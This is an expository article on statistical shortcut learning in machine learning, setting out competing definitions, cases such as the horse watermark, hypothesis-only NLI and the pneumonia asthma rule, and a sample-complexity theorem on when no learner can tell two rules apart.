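# Statistical Shortcuts in Machine Learning: Is the Learner or the Task at Fault?

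## What a statistical shortcut is and what blaming the learner means

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The examples are inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them, and the program uses the rule to answer new inputs. A *statistical shortcut* is a rule that relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in the examples. It works well on the kind of data it came from but departs from the correct rule on inputs that such data rarely or never contain. Shortcuts are usually blamed on neural networks and on gradient descent, the method that trains them by many small corrections, but researchers disagree about whether this is fair.

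In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". For a third cow, also by the sea, the most specific label for the animal was "mammal". The service seems to have recognised cows partly by grass, though three pictures cannot prove it.

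Their main experiment is better controlled. They took 57,868 images from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals) at 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those ten places and 41.04% of images from places not used in training, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the two error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. A gap remained, so the scenery around the animal cannot fully explain it.

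Later models have the same problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a test of 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on 124 image questions with misleading cues. The best two models answered 37.9% correctly, 3.2 points below random guessing. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on these questions and 82.7% on randomly chosen questions without such cues from the same benchmarks. Newer models may do better.

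This shows that the failure happens but leaves its cause open. Beery and colleagues used a single network design for all their classification experiments, so their results don't show whether another method, trained on the same photographs, would have learned to recognise the animals wherever they stood. The method is at fault if another would have succeeded, but replacing it is a waste of effort if none would have.

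### The parts of a learning problem

A *learner* is any procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a prediction rule. It includes the class of models it searches, the search algorithm, and the loss, which is the formula that scores wrong answers during training. The *target rule* is the function that gives the correct label for every input. The *training distribution* describes how likely each input is to appear among the training examples.

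There are two quite different ways to say how good a rule is, and much of the dispute turns on them. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, set them against each other. Write $f$ for the rule that the learner returns, $f^*$ for the target rule, $\rho$ for the training distribution and $\ell$ for the loss on a single input. The *expected loss* is the average over inputs drawn from $\rho$:

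$$L_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\ell(f(x), f^*(x))\big]$$

The *worst-case loss* is the loss on whichever input the rule handles worst:

$$L^*(f) = \sup_{x}\, \ell(f(x), f^*(x))$$

(The paper's own formulas also allow one input to have several possible labels, and average over those first.) The second formula does not contain $\rho$. György and colleagues point out that the worst-case loss equals the highest expected loss over all input distributions, since a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input. Learning judged by worst-case loss is called *exact learning*.

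Most machine learning aims to minimize expected loss because it can be estimated from a sample. The average loss of a given rule on $n$ independent examples is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its expected loss, so a learner can reduce expected loss by reducing the average loss on its training examples. A sample provides no similar estimate of the worst-case loss.

Examples also never determine the rule by themselves, because infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, as Bell and Wang (2026) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the data.

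*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example of this. Each training picture showed a star or a moon. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules sort such pictures: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network learned to go by location, and its accuracy fell to chance level once location no longer matched the label.

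Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network would not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture. It could still have learned to count white pixels, and that rule would also have fit the training pictures. So another learner would have done better here, but only because its built-in preference happened to suit the problem, not because it got more out of the data.

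### Three definitions of a shortcut

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The same rule can count as a shortcut under one of the definitions in use but not under another.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training data and on fresh data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution succeeds. Identifying a shortcut this way requires someone to have run the right test, and it requires an intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is in the eye of the beholder. Bell and Wang found that researchers call a correlation spurious on four different grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to new data,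 a person would not use it, or using it does harm. So in the cow example, the target rule depends partly on what the developer intended.

György and colleagues define a statistical shortcut using a target rule, without referring to intentions. They say a learner has picked up a shortcut when its loss is "large" relative to the best possible loss. For the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, "large" means the loss from choosing labels at random. They don't specify which of the two losses they mean, but the definition comes right after the worst-case loss, and their later claims depend on reading it that way.

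It is a very strict standard. Suppose there are two labels and every input has one definite correct label. Random choice is wrong half the time on each input, so its worst-case loss is 1/2. A fixed rule that matches the target everywhere has a worst-case loss of 0. A fixed rule that is wrong on a single input has a worst-case loss of 1, because the supremum picks out exactly that input. There is nothing in between:

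$$L^*(f) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f = f^* \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same holds with more than two labels. Imagine a program that adds two numbers of up to ten digits each and gets exactly one of the $10^{20}$ possible pairs wrong. If all pairs are equally likely, its expected loss is $10^{-20}$. But its worst-case loss is 1, so it counts as a shortcut.

This definition covers much more than cases like the cows and grass. The faulty adder meets it without necessarily relying on any telltale feature, since it may just fail on some inputs. Even a rule that does badly on its own training distribution meets the definition, though most people would call that an ordinary failure. Li and colleagues reach a similar result using their own formal definition. They prove that if some feature tracks the label perfectly, every model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut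 feature. This result partly reflects how broad their definition is.

The strictness makes more sense for the problems György and colleagues care about. In deductive reasoning, one wrong step can spoil the conclusion, and a well-formed question has a definite set of right answers. They exclude image and speech recognition, where only the data define the solution and nobody can expect correctness on every possible input.

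Even for well-defined problems, the standard is hard to check. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many labelled examples it takes to prove, from behaviour alone, that a rule equals the target. They studied circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. If the candidate circuit is allowed just one gate more than the original size limit, the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of input bits. The extra gate can detect one particular pattern of bits and force a wrong answer there. Each pattern therefore gives a different faulty circuit, and each example rules out at most one of them.

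They also trained transformers, the networks behind language models, to recognise correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive checks but still failed on parts of a large held-out test set, often on different inputs from one another. A perfect score on a sample is therefore weak evidence that a rule is free of shortcuts in the strict sense.

The third definition concerns features. A *core feature* is a property of the input that the target rule depends on, such as the shape of the animal. A *shortcut feature* goes with the label in the training data, but the target rule does not depend on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, worked with artificial data in which neither feature settles the label. The core feature is the better predictor, and the shortcut feature is easier to extract from the input. When the two are correlated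 in the way these data are, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut feature. If fog half hides an animal, the grass under it is real evidence, and a classifier that ignored the grass would make more mistakes on pictures of that sort. Hermann and colleagues accordingly count only the excess:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

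Reliance here is a measure of how closely the model's answers follow the shortcut feature rather than the core feature.

Two test cases bring out how far the definitions diverge.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Is the adder with one wrong pair a shortcut? | Is a classifier a shortcut if it uses grass exactly as much as the best classifier for its training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
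| Geirhos and colleagues | The intended solution, on data unlike the training data | No, unless a test happens to contain that pair | Yes, if it fails on cows away from grass |
| György and colleagues | The target rule, on every input | Yes | Yes, if it mislabels anything |
| Hermann and colleagues | The best classifier for the training distribution | No, since it does not lean on any feature too much | No |

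### The claim that no particular learner is at fault

Using the strict definition, György and colleagues claim that learners other than neural networks also pick up shortcuts. They also claim that shortcuts are unavoidable on some problems, so "it is not the fault of a particular learner that they learn a shortcut". If two candidate rules agree on every input in a sample, the sample gives no learner a basis for choosing between them.

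The second claim is much stronger, because it says that on certain problems no learner can avoid shortcuts. Shortcuts could be common among every kind of learner even if, for each problem, some learner avoided them. The paper limits the impossibility to learners that see a limited number of examples and must succeed whichever of several target rules is the true one. This limit is needed because a procedure that ignores its data and always returns one fixed rule succeeds perfectly whenever that rule is the target.

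Whether the learner is at fault also depends on how shortcut bias is defined. Under Hermann and colleagues' measure, the optimal classifier has a shortcut bias of exactly zero, so there is always some rule without it. Someone who finds a shortcut bias in neural networks and someone who says that shortcuts are nobody's fault may both be right, because they are talking about different quantities.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem in which one feature completely determines the label, in training and everywhere else, so the rule with the lowest expected loss does not need the shortcut. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent still relies on the shortcut, which the paper attributes to a bias built into the training method. Because logistic regression is a linear model with no hidden layers,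 this result supports the claim that shortcuts do not require neural networks. It also shows that the learner is at fault on this problem. That verdict is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from György and colleagues, who made their claim about only some problems.

### Dividing up the task

The choice between blaming the learner and blaming the task is too coarse, because the task includes the target rule, the training distribution, and the *objective*. The objective is the standard that the returned rule has to meet, such as a low expected loss on the training distribution or a low worst-case loss. It differs from the loss that an algorithm lowers during training, which is part of the learner and serves as a proxy for the objective. If that loss is a bad proxy, the learner has a defect.

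Assigning blame also requires deciding whether the training data are part of the learner. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. That list is reasonable for explaining why a network learned a certain rule, but it is confusing for assigning blame, because a fault in the photographs would then count as a bias of the learner. György and colleagues treat a learner as a map from training data to predictors, which keeps the data separate from the learner.

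Blaming the learner means claiming that another learner, given the same number of examples from the same distribution and no advance knowledge of the target rule, would have returned a rule that better met the same objective.

A developer might train a classifier on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the pair that Bell and Wang discuss, and find that it relies on the background. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the label as well as the animal does. The training distribution is then at fault, and a different learner would rely on the animal only by luck.

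Suppose instead that ten of the photographs break the pattern. The data now distinguish the two rules, but a classifier that goes by the background is still right 99% of the time. A developer who asked for 95% average accuracy has got it, so her complaint is with the objective. If she had asked for a low worst-case loss, the same classifier would have failed.

The target rule can also be at fault. Some pictures may have no definite right answer, and then no learner can be exact on them. In other cases the target rule is definite but differs from a similar rule on so few inputs that a random sample of any practical size contains none of them. Choosing better examples can sometimes fix this second problem, so the fault lies with the target rule and the training distribution together.

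The learner itself may be at fault when the photographs distinguish going by the animal from going by the grass, the objective favours going by the animal, and the resulting classifier still goes by the grass.

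## Shortcuts learned by models that are not neural networks

The logistic regression that Puli and colleagues studied learned its shortcut from artificial data. Other researchers have found that non-neural models also learn shortcuts from photographs, sentences and hospital records to which nobody had deliberately added one. It is harder to show that one kind of learner takes shortcuts more readily than another, because that requires training both on the same data.

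### A copyright tag in pictures of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, used to test how well programs recognise 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom left. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the tags for many years.

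Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier that had learned to use the tag. The classifier describes small patches of a greyscale picture by the edges in them. It compares these descriptions with 256 clusters of typical patches found in the training pictures, and summarises the result as a list of numbers. It makes one summary for the whole picture and seven more for parts of it (three strips and four quarters), and joins all eight into a long list, the Fisher vector. A linear support vector machine then gives each number a weight. Roughly speaking, it picks the weights that leave the widest gap between training pictures with a horse and those without.

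The classifier seemed to do well on horses. Its average precision, which measures how reliably it ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45 out of 100. A deep neural network scored 81.60, and the difference was not statistically significant.

To see what the scores were based on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the classifier's output $f(x)$ for a picture among the pixels, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the output:

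$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For tagged horse pictures, the largest shares fell on the corner with the tag. The classifier no longer detected a horse in a horse picture after the researchers removed the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the tag. These edits are better evidence than the pixel shares because only the tag changed.

The tag cannot explain the whole score, because about four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the pixel maps automatically, they found that the classifier also relied on horses with riders, and on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

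Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. But the network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection than PASCAL VOC whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so this result doesn't show that it was the better learner. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the earlier training helped it. They attribute the support vector machine's behaviour partly to the small and uniform training set, and partly to the division of the picture into regions, which lets the classifier concentrate on one part. The first cause lies in the data and the second in the learner, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

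The network also learned a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. A network can also learn to rely on the watermark in horse pictures. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a neural anomaly detector, trained to tell PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet pictures, whose heatmaps highlighted the watermark rather than the horse.

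Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that supposedly could count and became a scientific sensation around 1900. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. This account is short and second-hand, so it is best treated as an anecdote. If it is accurate, hiding the face was the same kind of test as removing the tag.

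### Guessing the answer from half the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large dataset for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed paid workers a picture caption and asked them to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. Someone who reads one of the new sentences without the caption should have little idea which of the three it is.

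Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained the text classifier fastText on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

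The classifier could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. To write something false, they often used words like "nobody" or described someone sleeping, since sleep rules out most activities. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or mentioned that the scene was outdoors. To write something that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a detail, which tended to make the sentence longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors." Clinical text can have the same problem. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), fastText scored 62.6 on a clinical dataset from the second sentences alone, while always guessing the most common label scored 33.3.

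It is debatable whether fastText is a neural network. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), who introduced it in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, call it a linear model, but they draw it with a hidden layer and train it by stochastic gradient descent, as people train networks. If $x$ holds the normalised counts of the words and short phrases in a text, the predicted label probabilities are

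$$\text{softmax}(BAx)$$

The matrix $A$ assigns a vector to each word and averages these vectors, $B$ turns the average into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A typical neural network would apply a nonlinear function between $A$ and $B$. Without one, the product $BA$ is a single matrix, and the model is linear, like logistic regression. With three labels, the hidden layer limits which matrices $BA$ can be only if it has fewer than three units. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) likewise concludes that the hidden layer is not required for better accuracy.

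The fastText model is a linear classifier trained like a neural network. The result does not depend on whether it counts as one, because Gururangan and colleagues report in a footnote that logistic regression gave similar results. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at about the same time, uses a recurrent neural network as its main model, so it is not evidence about non-neural learners. That network scored 69.0% on SNLI from the second sentence alone, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets tested.

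A classifier given only the second sentence cannot learn the intended rule. Its success shows that the data contain the cue and that a simple learner can use it, but not that the learner would still rely on the cue if it were given both sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues tested three neural models trained on both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall. It was right on 93.4% of the examples that fastText had labelled correctly from the second sentence alone, but on only 72.7% of the others. We would expect this gap if the model relied on the same cues as fastText, though the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

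In the Story Cloze test, a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that in 2017 Schwartz and others reached the best results of the time with a linear classifier that used features of the endings' writing style and had no access to the story.

### Comparing learners on the same data

Gradient descent is also often blamed for shortcuts, but models can learn them without it. The Naive Bayes classifier, for example, doesn't use gradient descent. It counts how often each word occurs with each label in the training data and combines the resulting probabilities as if the words were independent.

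Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, compared a non-neural classifier with BERT, a pretrained neural language model. They had three language models write new second sentences for part of SNLI, using the instructions given to the human workers. For each of the four versions, the human-written original and the three new ones, they trained both classifiers on only the second sentences of about 134,000 pairs. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

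| Who wrote the second sentences | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Naive Bayes achieved about four fifths of BERT's gain over guessing on the human-written sentences and more than nine tenths on GPT-4's. It did well on GPT-4's sentences because they often repeat phrases, such as "swimming in a pool", which appears in more than 10,000 of the false ones.

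BERT outperformed naive Bayes on every version, but it may have done so because it was better at finding whatever information the second sentence contains. BERT takes word order into account and had already been trained on a great deal of other text, whereas this naive Bayes model used only single words. Neither classifier had access to the first sentence, so the comparison measures how well each can use a shortcut. It does not show that neural networks are more likely to use one when they could use the intended rule instead.

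To compare how much learners rely on shortcuts, a study would have to train each one on data where both the shortcut and the intended solution work, then test it on inputs where only the shortcut has changed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a test of this kind. Its models predict which of two search algorithms will find a lower point of a mathematical function, based on numerical features of the function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order changes many of the features but not which algorithm does better.

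Accuracy here is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. A model with all the features scored 0.85 on ordinary functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both, so testing only on ordinary functions would have made it look much worse than the first model.

The person running the test supplies the learning model, so they could test decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks on identical data. A difference between their drops would then be evidence about the learners. The horse pictures cannot provide that evidence because the two classifiers were trained differently, and the sentence experiments cannot because they removed the alternative.

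### A rule that fits the records but is wrong for the decision

In the mid-1990s, a large American project investigated whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models were to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a problem with one of the methods tested, which learned explicit if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

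Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but the rule that asthma lowers their risk of death matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The explanation seems to have started as the judgement of the project's doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by AAAS, they said on seeing the rule that it was probably a true pattern. The explanation is plausible, but it does not come from an experiment, which would have meant withholding care from some patients.

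Logistic regression learned the same thing, giving asthma a negative weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a more flexible model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model adds up separate contributions from individual features and from a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

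Here $y$ is 1 if the patient died, $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts that probability to log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one of the 46 features, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for one of ten pairs. Anyone can therefore look up how the model uses a given feature, and see that it lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

The model was also the most accurate of the five compared on these data, with an AUC of 0.858. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Boosted trees scored 0.849, random forests 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. These figures don't measure how much each method relied on asthma, so they don't show which methods are more susceptible to the shortcut.

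No one observed the shortcut in the project's neural networks, although people sometimes tell the story as if someone had. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned it, but the wording in the 2017 slides is only "probably". Both statements are inferences from the rule learner. The known cases may well over-represent models that people can read, because shortcuts are easier to find in them.

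The asthma rule is wrong for admissions because the records answer a different question from the one the hospital is asking:

$$\text{recorded: } P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, usual care}) \qquad \text{needed: } P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, sent home})$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of asthmatic patients die under the intensive care they usually get but 25% would die at home, and that the figures for other patients are 11% and 13%. A model trained on the records will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. If a hospital then sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it will start with the asthmatics, and five times as many of them will die.

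Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of the 46 features describes the treatment a patient went on to receive. The effect of asthma is therefore mixed up with the effect of the care it prompted. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that they too received earlier or more aggressive care. It treated a missing blood urea nitrogen test as a good sign, apparently because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. In effect, the model had learned to use the doctors' judgement, which would not be available to a system meant to advise them beforehand.

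Unlike the horse tag, which has nothing to do with being a horse, asthma would also be used in a correct rule for admissions, but in the opposite direction. The learners did nothing wrong if the aim was to predict recorded deaths. But if the aim was to decide who could safely go home, the labels were unsuitable, and a learner that fit them better would not necessarily have been safer.

People could still correct the rule, because they knew something that the records did not contain. In logistic regression, they could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive. In the newer model, they could delete or redraw the asthma curve. Caruana and colleagues also list ways to repair a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks had reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project rejected them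 because nobody could tell what other dangerous rules they might contain.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in later slides that the unedited model is correct for actuarial purposes. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive, and under that care asthma indicates a lower risk.

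## Why no learner can separate rules that the data do not separate

The pneumonia records left out the care that patients later received, so no learner could have worked out from them what would happen to asthmatics sent home. Even when the data leave nothing out, every label is correct, and every possible input is equally likely to appear, two different rules may still fit all the examples, and the learner then has to guess between them. György and colleagues based a theorem on this observation, about how many examples any learner needs. The theorem is the main support for their claim that some shortcuts are nobody's fault.

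Their example is a program that compares two numbers. The input $x$ is a string of $d$ bits, where $d$ is even. The first half of the string is one number in binary, LEFT, and the second half is another, RIGHT. There are two candidates for the target rule:

$$h_{\geq}(x) = 1 \text{ if LEFT} \geq \text{RIGHT, otherwise } 0$$

$$h_{>}(x) = 1 \text{ if LEFT} > \text{RIGHT, otherwise } 0$$

With three bits for each number, there are 64 possible inputs:

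| Inputs | How many | Label from $h_{\geq}$ | Label from $h_{>}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT is larger | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| RIGHT is larger | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| The numbers are equal | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The rules disagree only on the eight ties. Suppose each training example is equally likely to be any of the 64 inputs. An example is not a tie with probability 7/8, so twenty independent examples include no ties with probability $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 7%. When that happens, the learner receives the same labelled examples whichever rule is the target, so it can only guess how to label ties.

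The two rules are equally simple. Both are linear. Each multiplies the six bits by 4, 2, 1, −4, −2 and −1, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. They differ only in the threshold, which is 0 for $h_{\geq}$ and 1 for $h_{>}$.

### The proof

Let $p$ be the probability that two candidate rules, $h$ and $h'$, give different labels to a random input from the training distribution $\rho$. A learner fails if it returns anything other than the target rule. György and colleagues prove that, for any $\rho$, every learner with fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples fails with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of the targets $h$ and $h'$.

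Let $D_h$ be the sample of $n$ inputs labelled by $h$, let $D_{h'}$ be the same inputs labelled by $h'$, and let $A(D)$ be the rule that the learner returns when given the data $D$. A single input avoids the region where the rules disagree with probability $1-p$. The inputs are independent, so all $n$ of them avoid it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If they do, the labels match everywhere and $D_h$ and $D_{h'}$ are the same dataset. The learner therefore returns the same rule in both cases. That rule cannot equal both $h$ and $h'$, so at least one of the statements $A(D_h) \neq h$ and $A(D_{h'}) \neq h'$ must be true. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives

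$$(1-p)^n \leq \Pr(A(D_h) \neq h) + \Pr(A(D_{h'}) \neq h') \leq 2\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the larger of the two failure probabilities. Finally, $n$ tries hit the region of disagreement with probability at most $np$, so they all miss it with probability at least $1-np$. Putting the two together:

$$\varphi \geq \frac{(1-p)^n}{2} \geq \frac{1-np}{2}$$

If $n$ is below $1/(2p)$, then $np$ is below 1/2, and $\varphi$ is more than 1/4.

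The argument also holds for learners that make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network, because one can compare two runs that make the same random choices. It holds for any model class, search method or computing time, so a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm would not help.

For two rules, the bound $(1-p)^n/2$ cannot be raised, because a simple learner attains it. If the sample contains an input on which the rules disagree, the learner returns the rule that matches that input's label. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It fails with probability exactly $(1-p)^n/2$, whichever rule is the target.

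The theorem also covers larger sets of candidate rules. In that case $p$ is the probability that the two rules hardest to tell apart disagree, since a learner that must handle every candidate must handle those two.

### From three bits to fifty

In the 3-bit case, $p$ is 1/8 and the theorem covers samples of fewer than four examples. That is hardly a burden. But there are $2^{d/2}$ ties among $2^d$ inputs, so in general

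$$p = \frac{2^{d/2}}{2^d} = 2^{-d/2}$$

Each extra bit in the two numbers halves $p$ and doubles the number of examples in the bound.

| Bits in each number | Share of inputs that are ties | $1/(2p)$ | Chance that 1,000 random examples include no tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 4 | About $10^{-58}$ |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 512 | 38% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 1 in $2^{50}$ | $2^{49}$ | All but about 1 in $10^{12}$ |

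For $d = 100$, the last row, the bound is $2^{49}$ examples, or about 560 trillion. A learner would need almost 18 years to process them at a million examples a second. György and colleagues give the requirement as $2^{d/2}$ examples in their discussion, twice what the theorem yields, but the difference hardly matters at this size. Even a sample of $2^{50}$ examples would contain no ties about 37% of the time.

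Proposition 3.1 is a simpler case of the theorem. It compares a rule that labels every input 0 with a rule that labels the all-zero string 1 and everything else 0. These rules disagree on one of the $2^d$ inputs, so for uniformly random inputs $p = 2^{-d}$. With 100 bits, the theorem's bound is $2^{99}$ examples, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

A learner can fail even when the training distribution covers every kind of input, so the common explanation that some kind was missing is not always right. In Proposition 3.1, every input has the same positive probability in training, and the learner still fails. Failure depends on how often the distribution produces inputs that distinguish the rules, which can be almost never even when each such input has positive probability.

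In the proposition's example, the learner sees only the label 0 until it draws the all-zero string, so someone could blame the lopsided labels. Comparing numbers avoids this objection because each rule assigns the label 1 to about half the inputs. For 3-bit numbers, the rules assign it to 36 and 28 of the 64 inputs, and the proportions get closer to half as the numbers get longer.

### Why the usual guarantee still holds

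Learning theory has a well-known guarantee for linear rules that may seem to contradict all this. It depends on the *VC dimension* of a class of rules, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on inputs with $d$ components, the VC dimension is $d+1$. Suppose some unknown linear rule labelled the data, and a learner returns any linear rule that fits all $n$ examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss is at most of the order of

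$$\frac{d \log(n/\delta)}{n}$$

This holds whatever the input distribution and whichever linear rule is the target.

The logarithm arises partly from allowing any rule that fits the examples. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that for some distributions there is a real chance that a linear rule fits every example and still has an expected loss of order $d \ln(n/d)/n$. Learners that choose more carefully among the rules that fit can reach $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training examples of both classes. The guaranteed loss therefore shrinks roughly as $d/n$.

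With 100 bits and a million examples, $d/n$ is 1 in 10,000, leaving constants aside. The chance that the million examples include a tie is less than one in a billion, so the learner almost certainly has no evidence about ties, yet it meets the guarantee easily. If it guesses wrong about ties and gets everything else right, its expected loss is $2^{-50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, but its worst-case loss is 1.

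The two results cannot contradict each other in this way for any pair of rules, because $p$ is also the expected loss of returning the wrong rule of the two. The theorem applies when $n$ is below $1/(2p)$, or equivalently when $p$ is below $1/(2n)$. So whenever two rules are too similar for $n$ examples to separate them reliably, returning the wrong one has an expected loss below $1/(2n)$, which is well within a guarantee of order $d/n$. Making the ties rarer therefore makes exact learning harder but reduces the expected loss from failing at it.

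The guarantee holds for every input distribution, provided the training and test examples come from the same one. An input too rare to appear in training is then also too rare to matter much in the test. Testing the program only on ties changes the distribution, and a program with the wrong rule will get every answer wrong.

There is also good news about exact learning in the long run. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, consider a finite set $H$ of candidate rules and a fixed distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest expected loss of any candidate that sometimes errs. The probability that some such candidate fits all $n$ examples is at most

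$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of examples $n$ grows. But for the two comparison rules, $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-d/2}$, so the number of examples needed before that chance falls appreciably grows exponentially with the number of bits $d$. With 100 bits, it barely falls until $n$ is near $2^{50}$.

### What one tie would settle

A single labelled tie would be enough to identify the target. If the learner sees 5 and 5 with the label 1, only $h_{\geq}$ remains consistent with the data. The problem is that random sampling rarely produces a tie.

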